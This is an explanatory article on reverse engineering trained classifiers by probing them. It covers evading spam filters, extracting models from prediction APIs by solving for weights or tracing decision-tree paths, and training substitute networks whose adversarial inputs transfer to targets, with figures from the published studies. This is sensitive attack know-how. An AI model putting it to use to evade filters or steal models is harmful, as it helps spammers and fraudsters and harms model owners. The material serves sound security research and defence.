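# Reverse Engineering Trained Models by Probing Them

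## What does it mean to reverse engineer a classifier by probing it?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into legitimate and malicious, a fraud detector does the same with card payments, and an image classifier picks one of many labels for a photograph. Usually a training algorithm, not a person, derives the sorting rule from examples. The owner usually keeps this rule private but must let other people submit inputs and see the results for the program to be useful. Reverse engineering a classifier by probing it means sending it inputs and using the results to try to infer the hidden rule. Spammers, fraudsters and commercial rivals all have reasons to do this.

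### A message filter and its answers

Suppose a filter accepts or rejects incoming messages based on their features, which are measurable properties such as whether a certain word occurs. This filter uses only two features, the number of links (L) and the number of words in capitals (C). It computes the score 2L + C and rejects any message that scores above 6. A message with two links and one word in capitals scores 5, so the filter accepts it. If the same message had a third link, it would score 7 and the filter would reject it. The two weights (2 and 1) and the threshold (6) are the filter's parameters. On a chart of L against C, the line 2L + C = 6 separates the accepted messages from the rejected ones. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to another.

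The parameters come from training data, in this case messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. The training algorithm adjusts the weights and the threshold to make the filter's answers match those marks as closely as it can. Real filters can have the same structure but be much larger. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled themselves, using almost 290,000 yes/no features extracted from the messages. Both filters were linear, meaning that they added up weighted features and compared the sum with a threshold, as the toy filter does. The boundary of each filter is a flat surface in a space of almost 290,000 dimensions. A neural network's boundary can bend and fold, but it is defined in the same way.

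Classifiers differ in how much an answer gives away. A hard label names only the winning class, here "accept" or "reject". Confidence scores give a probability for every class. A common way to produce them is the logistic function, which for the toy filter would turn a score s into

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 6)).

The filter then gives a message that scores 7 a 73% chance of being malicious, and one that scores 25 a chance of almost exactly 100%. With hard labels, the two would look identical, since the filter rejects both. The confidence scores show that the first message is just across the boundary and the second is far beyond it.

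Someone has black-box access to a model if they can send it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its parameters or training data. The deployed model under attack is the target model, and each input the attacker sends to learn from the output is a query, or probe. In the scenario that Lowd and Meek simulated, the attacker mails messages to a test account behind the filter and notes which ones the filter blocks. The owner cannot simply close the channel that probes use, because ordinary users' inputs arrive through it too, as Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) point out in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*.

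Attackers have a query budget, the number of queries they can afford or can send unnoticed. Theoretical work tends to omit another limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) observes that a real attacker cannot enter feature values directly into the classifier. A spammer has to write an actual email that produces the intended features, and for some combinations of features no such email may exist.

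### Evading, copying and recovering parameters

Attackers probe for different ends, and the ends differ a good deal in how much the attacker must learn.

Evasion means getting an input that should be rejected accepted. A spammer has a sales pitch in mind and wants the filter to let through something close to it. Lowd and Meek put this in terms of a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse a message x serves the spammer than the original pitch does; in the simplest version it counts the words that the spammer had to add or disguise. If c(x) = 0 means that classifier c accepts x, the spammer is looking for a message that attains the minimal adversarial cost:

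MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }.

Suppose the pitch contains five links and two words in capitals, which gives it a score of 12 on the toy filter, and that removing a link or a capitalised word counts as one change. Removing three links lowers the score to 6, and fewer changes would not get the pitch past the filter. To find these changes, the spammer needs to discover that a link adds more to the score than a capitalised word, but doesn't need to know the exact weights.

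Attackers can also evade a wider family of classifiers without full knowledge of them. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives algorithms for every classifier that splits the input space into two parts, at least one of them convex (a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). The algorithms find accepted inputs at close to minimal cost without reconstructing the decision boundary, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. According to Huang and colleagues, even for linear filters, one of these algorithms needs fewer queries than the earlier approach of estimating the boundary first.

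An attacker with a larger budget may prefer to copy the filter by training their own model, called a substitute model, on the filter's answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "model extraction" for using black-box access to learn a close approximation of a target model. *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides the motives into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to collect data and train one, or without paying for each prediction. (When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed the market, Google required model owners who sold predictions to charge at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries.) In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack. For example, a spammer can privately test thousands of messages on a faithful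 copy, then send the real filter only the ones that worked. The copy may also leak information about the people whose data was used to train the target.

The most demanding aim is to recover the parameters themselves. Even unlimited queries cannot always identify them, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. A filter that computes 20L + 10C and rejects above 60 makes exactly the same decisions as the toy filter, so an attacker who sees only hard labels can never determine which of the two is running. Confidence scores would distinguish them, because under the logistic formula the message with a 73% probability of being malicious would score more than 99.9% on the scaled-up filter. In neural networks, some differences in parameters do not affect any output. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace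 negative ones with zero. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by a positive number c and dividing what leaves it by c does not change the function the network computes. Neither does reordering the units within a layer. The best an attacker can hope for is functional equivalence, a model that agrees with the target on every possible input.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two more aims to these three: inferring a model's architecture and reconstructing its training data.

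### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a copy is any good depends on what the attacker wants from it. Accuracy is how often the substitute is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes. Write f for the target, g for the substitute, x for an input and y for its true class; then

accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y] and fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)].

Suppose the target filter sorts 100 test messages and gets 10 wrong. Three attackers each train a substitute and run it on the same 100 messages.

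| Substitute | Messages it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the same 10 as the target | 90% | 100% |
| B | none | 100% | 90% |
| C | 10 that the target gets right | 90% | 80% |

Substitute B is a better filter than substitute A but a worse copy of the target. Substitute C is exactly as accurate as the target but disagrees with it on 20 messages, the 10 that the target gets wrong and another 10 that C gets wrong. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well an attacker has imitated a model. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict whenever the target is imperfect, as real targets are. Lowd and Meek, for example, set their filters to reject 10% of legitimate mail, although they thought that inconsistent labelling by the volunteers inflated the figure somewhat.

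A thief who wants a filter to use or sell would choose B, but a spammer would choose A, because the spammer needs to know which spam the target mistakenly lets through. A substitute that classifies all spam correctly wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues report it separately for inputs that resemble the training data and for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. In one experiment, their copy of a small neural network agreed with the target on 98.17% of the realistic inputs and 94.32% of the uniformly drawn ones. The second figure matters to an attacker who plans to send unusual inputs, as people trying to evade a classifier often do.

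### Two senses of "new training data"

Probing produces new training data, and the phrase can mean either of two things.

Reverse engineering a classifier by probing it can mean using a record of queries and answers to train a substitute. Each query, paired with the target's answer, is a labelled example, and a few thousand of them make a training set. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes an asymmetry between the two sides, in which the defender learns from the original training data, while the attacker, who has never seen those data, learns from probes of the finished model. The attacker's labels are the target's answers, including its mistakes. If a spam filter rejects a harmless newsletter, the record labels the newsletter as spam, and a substitute trained on that record will tend to make the same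 error. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies do it openly with their own models, often to get a smaller and cheaper version, and the technique is the same whether or not the original model's owner has agreed.

The phrase can also mean samples that the target accepts and that its owner may later use for retraining. Spam and ordinary mail both change, so owners periodically retrain their filters on recent messages. Huang and colleagues note that the current model usually selects or labels some of the data for the next one. A spam message that the filter accepts and no recipient reports can therefore enter the next training set as an example of legitimate mail.

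Huang and colleagues describe an attack that exploited such a cycle, though without probing. The target was a detector of abnormal traffic in a computer network. Its operators retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current detector had flagged. In the experiment, the attacker added a little extra traffic each week, in growing amounts. Traffic that passed one week shaped what the detector treated as normal the next, so it gradually lost the ability to detect the large attack at the end. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector began to miss many more attacks within a few weeks.

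Researchers usually distinguish exploratory attacks, such as probing, which don't interfere with training, from causative attacks, which tamper with the training data. Accepted samples blur this distinction because an attack that began with probes can end up influencing the next model. In the worst case, called data nullification, the accepted samples resemble legitimate data so closely that a model retrained on the same features cannot distinguish the two.

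### From poker hands to prediction services

The theory of learning by asking questions is older than the security problem. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by asking a teacher certain kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner presents one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In Angluin's poker example, the set consists of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, so the learner deals two hands and asks whether the first wins. If the items are instead messages and the set is everything that a filter accepts, a membership query is a probe answered with a hard label.

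Each such query yields one bit of information, so some rules take a very large number of queries to learn. Angluin shows that if the unknown set contains a single string of n binary digits, a learner may need 2^n − 1 membership queries to find it. If a filter accepted exactly one combination of 20 yes/no features, an attacker could need more than a million probes to find it. No useful mail filter works that way. Attackers succeed because practical classifiers generalise by treating similar inputs alike, so a few answers reveal a lot about how they treat other inputs.

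Angluin's teacher is cooperative, but in the early 2000s people began to put similar queries to systems whose owners would rather not answer. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented an attack that used a second spam filter to find words that the target associated with legitimate mail, guided by the target's responses. Formal analyses at that time still assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, which Lowd and Meek rejected as unrealistic. They defined adversarial classifier reverse engineering as the task of learning enough about a classifier to construct attacks on it. They considered a class of classifiers learnable in this sense if an attacker can always find their most preferred accepted input with a polynomial number of queries, and they proved exact or approximate results of this kind for linear filters.

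By 2016 the typical target had become a model run as an online prediction service. Several companies offered these services, and some let customers charge others for each query. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores along with the label. Tramèr and colleagues showed how much these scores help an attacker. On Amazon's and BigML's services, they used between 650 and 4,013 queries to extract models that matched their targets on every input tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. Jagielski and colleagues later attacked a much larger model, an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues covers extraction from language models, image generators and models of graph data.

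### What the attacker knows

An attacker with black-box access may still know something about the model. Sethi and Kantardzic make the typical assumption that the attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, perhaps from publications or educated guesses, but not the type of model, its parameters or the training data. Lowd and Meek assumed less knowledge. Their simulated spammer started with one legitimate message and one spam message and, for most of the attack, could use at most 23,000 English dictionary words out of the filter's 290,000 features. Huang and colleagues generally assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data. An attacker targeting a commercial service may have little to guess about the features, since the provider tells customers which ones the model expects.

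The more generous assumptions about what an attacker knows rest on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except for the key. Designs leak, and replacing one is slow and expensive, whereas a compromised key can be changed quickly. Huang and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also caution that a defender may be too pessimistic in planning for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, and so could rebuild the classifier exactly.

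The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, and the difference favours the attacker. A classifier's parameters are the closest thing it has to a key. Cryptographers design ciphers so that the outputs don't reveal the key, but a classifier's outputs are useful because they reflect its parameters, so each unaltered output reveals a little about them.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to defences against probing too. A defender may replace the single filter with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one answer, and add an agreement check, which treats disagreement among the models as a sign of attack. Or the defender may use output obfuscation, which means withholding, blurring, randomising or falsifying the answers so that an attacker learns less from them. Either measure can look strong against an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attacker, who knows which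 defence is in use and adjusts to it, is harder to stop, and a defence that fails against such an attacker was relying on secrecy.

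## How can a simple classifier's rule be read from its answers?

Suppose a filter has two features, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and rejects an input when 2a + b exceeds 1. An attacker who knows only that the filter is linear and sees only hard labels (accept or reject) can find the rule by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the boundary.

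The attacker first sets b to 0. The filter accepts a = 0 and rejects a = 1, so the boundary lies between them. At the midpoint, a = 0.5, the sum is exactly 1, which does not exceed the limit. The filter accepts, so the boundary is at 0.5 or above. The filter then rejects 0.75 and 0.625, and the attacker keeps halving the remaining range. Ten halvings shrink the range to 1/1,024 of its original width, which puts the boundary at a = 0.5 to within about 0.001. The attacker then sets b to 0.5, searches again, and finds the boundary at a = 0.25.

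Two points determine a straight line. Between these two, b rose by 0.5 while a fell by 0.25, so a unit of a must count twice as much as a unit of b. The attacker has used 24 probes, including the four at the ends of the ranges, to find this 2:1 ratio of the weights to within half a percent. Ten more halvings per point would reduce the error in each point to about one millionth.

The attacker would have learned much less from random inputs, because few of them land near the boundary. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, illustrate this with a single threshold. Locating it to within ε takes a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε, but a number of bisection queries proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of 0.001, that is roughly a thousand random examples or ten queries.

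Being able to invent inputs can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker can only submit n real messages, whose features lie on a circle. A straight boundary can separate any single message from the rest, so finding that message may take close to n queries. An attacker who can also submit points off the circle can go back to bisection. Wang and Dughmi show that, for linear classifiers with two features, inventing inputs reduces the number of queries from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). It doesn't help with every rule. If a filter accepted only a narrow interval somewhere in the middle of a feature's range, the attacker would have to find a point in that interval before using bisection to locate its ends.

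### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek avoid that hunt by giving the attacker one accepted and one rejected message to start with. In the linear version of their cost function, changing feature i of the spammer's original pitch p by one unit costs uᵢ, so that

cost(x) = u₁|x₁ − p₁| + … + uₙ|xₙ − pₙ|.

Finding the lowest-cost accepted message may take too many queries, so they also define an approximate version of the problem. A class of classifiers is "ACRE k-learnable" (short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of features and the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting messages.

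If the features are continuous, the attacker starts from a rejected message and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted one. When the answer flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most n queries for n features. The attacker then bisects along that feature to find a point just inside the boundary, moves a known distance away from the boundary, and measures how far each of the other features must change to cross it. Features that need a smaller change have a larger weight.

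Once the attacker knows the weights, they need to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. For example, a pitch at a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 scores 2.5 on the filter above. If both features cost the same to change, the attacker should lower a by 0.75, which removes 1.5 points. Removing any of those points through b would cost more. Lowd and Meek prove that this method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses.

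Lowd and Meek's two spam filters, however, used yes/no features. Each word is either present or absent, so bisection is impossible, and even finding out which words matter can be very hard. Suppose every word but one has a whole-number weight, the remaining word has weight 0.5, and the filter rejects totals above 11. That word changes the answer only in a message whose other weights add up to exactly 11. To learn whether it ever matters, the attacker has to find out whether any such combination exists. Lowd and Meek prove that this question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it efficiently in every case.

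The attacker can still find an accepted message with few changes from the pitch without knowing all this. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists every word in which that message differs from the pitch. It undoes these changes one by one, keeping each reversal that the filter still accepts. It also tries to replace any two changes with a single new one, and it stops when neither step works. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would have to lower the score by more than the two weakest changes in the current message together, so the algorithm could still make a swap. The result therefore has at most twice the minimum number of changes. The proof requires every change to count equally.

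The attacker did better than this guarantee in the experiment on filters trained on Hotmail messages. The experiment used two linear filters, one with weights set by naive Bayes and the other by maximum entropy, both standard methods. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, and counted each added or disguised word as one change.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
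|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

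In more than half of the runs, the message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and in the worst case it needed 50% more. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the answer, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The number of queries is also a serious obstacle, since a spammer who sent 261,000 test messages to one account would be conspicuous. Using a short word list cut the number of queries about tenfold but required a few more changes to the pitch. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that knowledge of spam would allow one that needed far fewer queries. They did not test whether the findings would still hold after the filter was retrained.

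The naive Bayes filter was harder to evade because fewer of its words had large weights. The attacker needed more changes, and so had more combinations to try.

An attacker can also bisect on the cost itself and ignore the weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, keep two bounds on the minimum cost. At the upper bound, C⁻, the attacker already has an accepted message. Up to the lower bound, C⁺, the classifier rejects everything. The next cost to test is the geometric mean of the two, √(C⁻C⁺), and the search ends when their ratio is at most 1 + ε, which takes

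⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉ steps.

If the bounds start a factor of 1,024 apart and the attacker accepts a cost 1% above the minimum, the formula gives ten steps. A single step may take many queries, because the attacker has to establish whether the classifier rejects every message up to the tested cost. Under a linear cost function, these messages form a diamond around the pitch, with two corners for every feature. If the rejected region is convex, the attacker needs to test only the corners, because a convex region that contains all of them contains the whole diamond. Nelson and colleagues concede that probing around the pitch in this way makes the purpose of the queries easier to guess.

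### Solving for the weights

Confidence scores reduce the work to school algebra. Logistic regression, one of the most common linear classifiers, has a weight w for each of its d features and a constant β, the bias. It adds up the weighted features and the bias, and turns the sum into a probability p with the logistic function. Rearranging that function gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

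The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can compute from the score. The right side is linear in the unknown weights and bias, so each answer gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to determine them, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose the filter from the start of this section computed the sum 2a + b − 1 and returned the probability of rejection. The attacker submits a = 0, b = 0 and gets 26.9%, which is log-odds of −1, so the bias is −1. The input a = 1, b = 0 returns 73.1%, or log-odds of 1. That is 2 more than the bias, so the weight of a is 2. The input a = 0, b = 1 returns 50%, or log-odds of 0. That is 1 more than the bias, so the weight of b is 1. These three probes recover the rule exactly, including its scale, which no number of hard labels could reveal.

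Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on two-class models trained on several data sets. It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so copying a model may cost very little even if training it was expensive. Anyone who expected to make more than d + 1 paid queries would have saved money by extracting the model first.

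With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but the attacker can solve them numerically with the kind of software that trains such models (the method also extends to small neural networks). A model with c classes has c(d + 1) unknowns, and that many queries were enough to copy the model perfectly in every case Tramèr and colleagues tried.

Researchers tested extraction on Amazon's service in 2016, so the results reflect its prices and settings at that time. They extracted a model that recognised handwritten digits, with 10 classes and 64 features, using 10 × 65 = 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. A model that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Amazon sorted each of that model's numerical features into bins before applying the weights, so the researchers first had to locate the edges of the bins by bisection. The documentation didn't explain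 all of the processing, so they guessed the missing details, attempted an extraction under each guess and checked whether the copy matched.

Withholding the scores makes copying slower but doesn't prevent it. On the same two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues found that the method of Lowd and Meek needed about 2,050 hard-label queries on average, fifty times as many as equation solving. A strategy they call adaptive retraining did better when queries were limited. The attacker trains a provisional copy on the answers so far, sends the target the inputs that this copy classifies with the least confidence, and retrains. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of the inputs tested.

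Later methods extract classifiers from hard labels with fewer queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that extraction is the same task as active learning, in which a program chooses which examples someone should label. Any active learning algorithm that invents its own examples is therefore also an extraction attack with the same query count. One such algorithm learns a linear boundary through the origin in d dimensions with about 2d log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the error in the boundary's direction. In the paper's experiments, it copied most linear classifiers with about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices.

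### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a size exceeds 40. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, an endpoint with a label and a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so a small change to an input usually doesn't change the score. A tree has no weights to solve for, but the score can identify which leaf an input reached. Tramèr and colleagues based their path-finding attack on this.

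In their example, a tree classifies items by colour and by a size between 0 and 100. The attacker submits a red item of size 50 and notes which leaf it reaches. Sizes 0 and 100 lead to two other leaves, so the tree must test size, and bisection finds the thresholds at 40 and 60. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries the other colours, all of which lead to other leaves. The first leaf therefore holds red items with sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker repeats the process from each newly found leaf until none remain unexplored.

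The attack misses a threshold if the leaves on either side have the same label and score. One public tree for detecting spam had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct combinations of label and score. After 42,324 queries, the copy agreed with the tree on 87.20% of realistic inputs. Some services also answered queries with missing features, returning the result for the point in the tree where the missing value was needed. This let the attacker reconstruct the tree one level at a time, starting from the first test, and raised agreement on the spam tree to 99.70% with 21,808 queries. Both methods perfectly copied a tree of tax records with 318 leaves, all distinguishable, but leaving out features reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

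BigML was the other commercial service in the 2016 tests. Tramèr and colleagues used incomplete queries there to copy a credit-scoring tree in 1,150 queries and a tree built from a survey about steak in 4,013. The second attack took about 35 minutes, mostly spent waiting for the service to reply.

*TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on stealing trees from protected hardware, points out that a provider can remove the shortcut simply by refusing incomplete queries. If the provider also withholds the scores, path-finding can no longer use them to identify the tree's leaves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore attacked trees using only hard labels and described the efficiency as comparable. According to *TrEEStealer*, however, their attack needed even more queries than path-finding for a slight gain in accuracy.

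Explanations can reveal more than scores do. A counterfactual explanation shows a customer what would have changed the answer, such as the smallest increase in income that would have got a loan approved. This gives an attacker a point just across the decision boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses these points to copy decision trees exactly. Suppose the attacker asks about the centre of the input space, (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns (0.5, 0.4) as the nearest input with a different answer. The tree must therefore split the second feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the question at the centre of each part, until all inputs within each part get the same answer.

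This attack also works on random forests, which combine many trees. Path-finding cannot handle them because it needs to identify the leaf of a single tree. In experiments on single trees, Khouna and colleagues made perfect copies with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding needed. Some trees still require many queries. If the answers alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the attacker has to visit every square. The attack also relies on strong assumptions about the service, which must always return the nearest counterfactual and let the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region.

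### Seed, explore, exploit

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know what kind of model the target is. Sethi and Kantardzic dropped this requirement in 2017. Their attacker sees only hard labels and wants a large and varied set of accepted inputs, without needing to preserve a particular message. Their framework has three phases. In the seed phase, the attacker finds a first accepted input and, if necessary, a rejected one. In the explore phase, the attacker uses the query budget to learn about the accepted region, and in the exploit phase, the attacker uses that knowledge to mass-produce attack samples.

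The Anchor Points attack needs only an accepted seed. The attacker repeatedly picks an input that the classifier has accepted, shifts it at random and submits the result. If the classifier accepts it, it joins the collection of anchor points. The size of the shifts adapts to the answers:

R = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (accepted so far / probes so far).

The features are scaled from 0 to 1, with R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.5. The attacker takes steps close to 0.5 while the classifier accepts nearly every sample, and smaller steps as rejections increase. To produce an attack sample, the attacker picks two anchor points, shifts each slightly and takes a random point on the line between them. This requires no model of the classifier, but the samples stay close to those the attacker has already tested.

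The Reverse Engineering attack builds a model of the classifier. The attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected input, finds the midpoint between them, and moves from there at right angles to the line joining them. The attacker submits this new point, adds it to the collection of accepted or rejected inputs according to the answer, and draws the next pair from these collections. The probes gather near the boundary and spread out along it. The attacker then trains a linear substitute on all the answers and tests candidate samples on it, which uses no queries and allows bolder variations.

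Sethi and Kantardzic tried both attacks on ten data sets, three of them from security: spam, network intrusions, and mouse movements used to tell people from bots. Each attack had 1,000 probes to explore the classifier and then produced 2,000 samples. Random guessing found the seeds in fewer than 50 tries on average for every data set. Against linear classifiers, an average of 97.7% of the Anchor Points samples and about 91% of the Reverse Engineering samples got past them.

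The results varied more when the target was not linear. Anchor Points usually still succeeded, but only 8% of its samples evaded a decision tree trained on the spam data. Random shifts across all 57 features tended to miss the few that the tree relied on. The linear substitute in the Reverse Engineering attack was often too crude for trees and forests, and the attack's success rate fell to 27% against a random forest trained on the network data.

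Another test used Google's Cloud Prediction service, and Google did not disclose what type of model it ran. After 1,000 probes, which cost about $0.50 at 2017 prices, between 97% and 100% of the samples from both attacks evaded detection on the three security data sets. The substitute for the spam model classified only 48.1% of the original data correctly, yet the service accepted every sample the attacker had prepared with that substitute.

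That last result suggests that the attacker had an easy target more than a good understanding of it. In the tests on linear classifiers, the target accepted more than 90% of the Anchor Points probes on five of the ten data sets, so an attacker could hardly fail. Sethi and Kantardzic also counted a sample as a success whenever the classifier accepted it. They did not check whether it would still work as spam or as an intrusion, whereas Lowd and Meek's cost function penalises every change to the intended message.

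The variety of the samples helped the attacker. In a simulation on the same ten data sets, the defender blacklisted the first 2,000 attack samples and anything very similar, and the attacker then produced 2,000 more without further probing. The blacklist stopped about 45% of the new Anchor Points samples on average. On eight of the data sets, it stopped none of the Reverse Engineering samples.

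## How is a neural network copied from its answers?

A linear filter has one flat boundary, so a few points on it reveal the weights. A neural network that recognises images may have millions of parameters, and its boundary bends in ways that a few points cannot determine. Recovering the parameters themselves takes special methods that work only on some networks. Attackers more often train a second network to imitate the first, in a loop:

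1. Gather or generate some inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the substitute on all the recorded pairs of inputs and answers.
4. Use what the substitute has learned so far to choose or make the next inputs.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the substitute is good enough or the query budget runs out.

Some attackers skip step 4 and send all their queries at once. None of them needs to know the target's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). For images, the copy can usually be any reasonably large convolutional network, a common design that applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

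In step 3, training adjusts the substitute's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the target's. If the target returns confidence scores, the usual loss for one input is the cross-entropy

L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + … + p_K ln q_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the target's scores for the K classes and q₁ to q_K are the substitute's. Suppose the target gives a photograph 70% for cat, 25% for dog and 5% for truck. The loss is lowest when the substitute gives the same three scores. With a hard label, the attacker has to set p to 1 for cat and 0 for the rest, which leaves L = −ln q_cat. This is lowest when the substitute is 100% sure of a cat, so the substitute never learns that the animal looked a little like a dog.

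*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Every paper that compared the two kinds of answer got better copies from scores. Jagielski and colleagues made the scores more useful by raising each to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling them to add up to 1. This would turn the 70%, 25% and 5% into about 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives the lower-scoring classes more weight in training.

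The attacks differ mostly in where the inputs come from.

### A few real images and their variations

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied a network to evade it. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted networks for its customers. After 36 hours they could query a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time and returned only labels. MetaMind did not tell them what kind of network it was.

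The attacker started with very little data, either 150 digits from a standard test collection or 100 that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Querying with random noise had failed, because substitutes trained on the answers did not learn the task. The researchers instead made each new input from an old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_c(x)/∂x).

Here F_c is the substitute's score for c, the class that the target assigned to x. The derivative shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower that score. The attacker changes each pixel's brightness by λ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. The substitute's output changes quickly when the pixels shift this way, so the target's answers for the shifted images are especially useful for correcting the substitute. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400.

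Two refinements made the loop more accurate and reduced the number of queries. Repeated shifts in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range, so the attacker reverses the direction every few rounds. In a test on a network the researchers trained themselves, this raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds. The attacker can also stop the doubling by expanding only 400 randomly chosen images per round. This cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, and with both refinements the agreement was 82.90%.

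The substitutes for MetaMind's network classified digits poorly, but they were good enough for evasion. The one built from test images was right 81.20% of the time, and the one built from trackpad digits was right 67.00% of the time. *D-ADD* (2025) observes that copies made this way are generally much less accurate than others, because the attacker is trying to approximate the boundary rather than obtain a useful classifier.

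### Why evasive inputs carry over

The attacker can compute everything about the substitute, including how to fool it. One fast method shifts every pixel of an image by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the substitute's loss. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies. Papernot and colleagues measured these rates in 2016 with ε = 0.3, using targets that they had created for the purpose:

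| Target | Starting images for the substitute | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 test images | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 100 trackpad drawings | 78.72% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 test images | 96.19% |
| Google, digits | 100 test images | 88.94% |
| Their own network, 43 traffic signs | 500 or 1,000 test images | 64.24% to 69.03% |

The three commercial models misread only about 5% to 8% of unaltered digits. The attacks on Amazon and Google each used 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute. With 2,000 queries and the two refinements, the share of altered digits that Google's model misread rose to 97.72%.

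Evasive inputs carry over from the substitute to the target because models that perform the same task tend to respond to the same changes. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients (lists of derivatives, one per pixel) were correlated with the target's. A linear example shows why a partial match is enough. Suppose both models have 784 pixel weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3 in whichever direction raises the substitute's score. The substitute's score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 23.5. If the target's weights have the same sign as the substitute's at only three quarters of the pixels, the shifts at the other quarter lower the target's score, but it still rises by about 11.8 overall.

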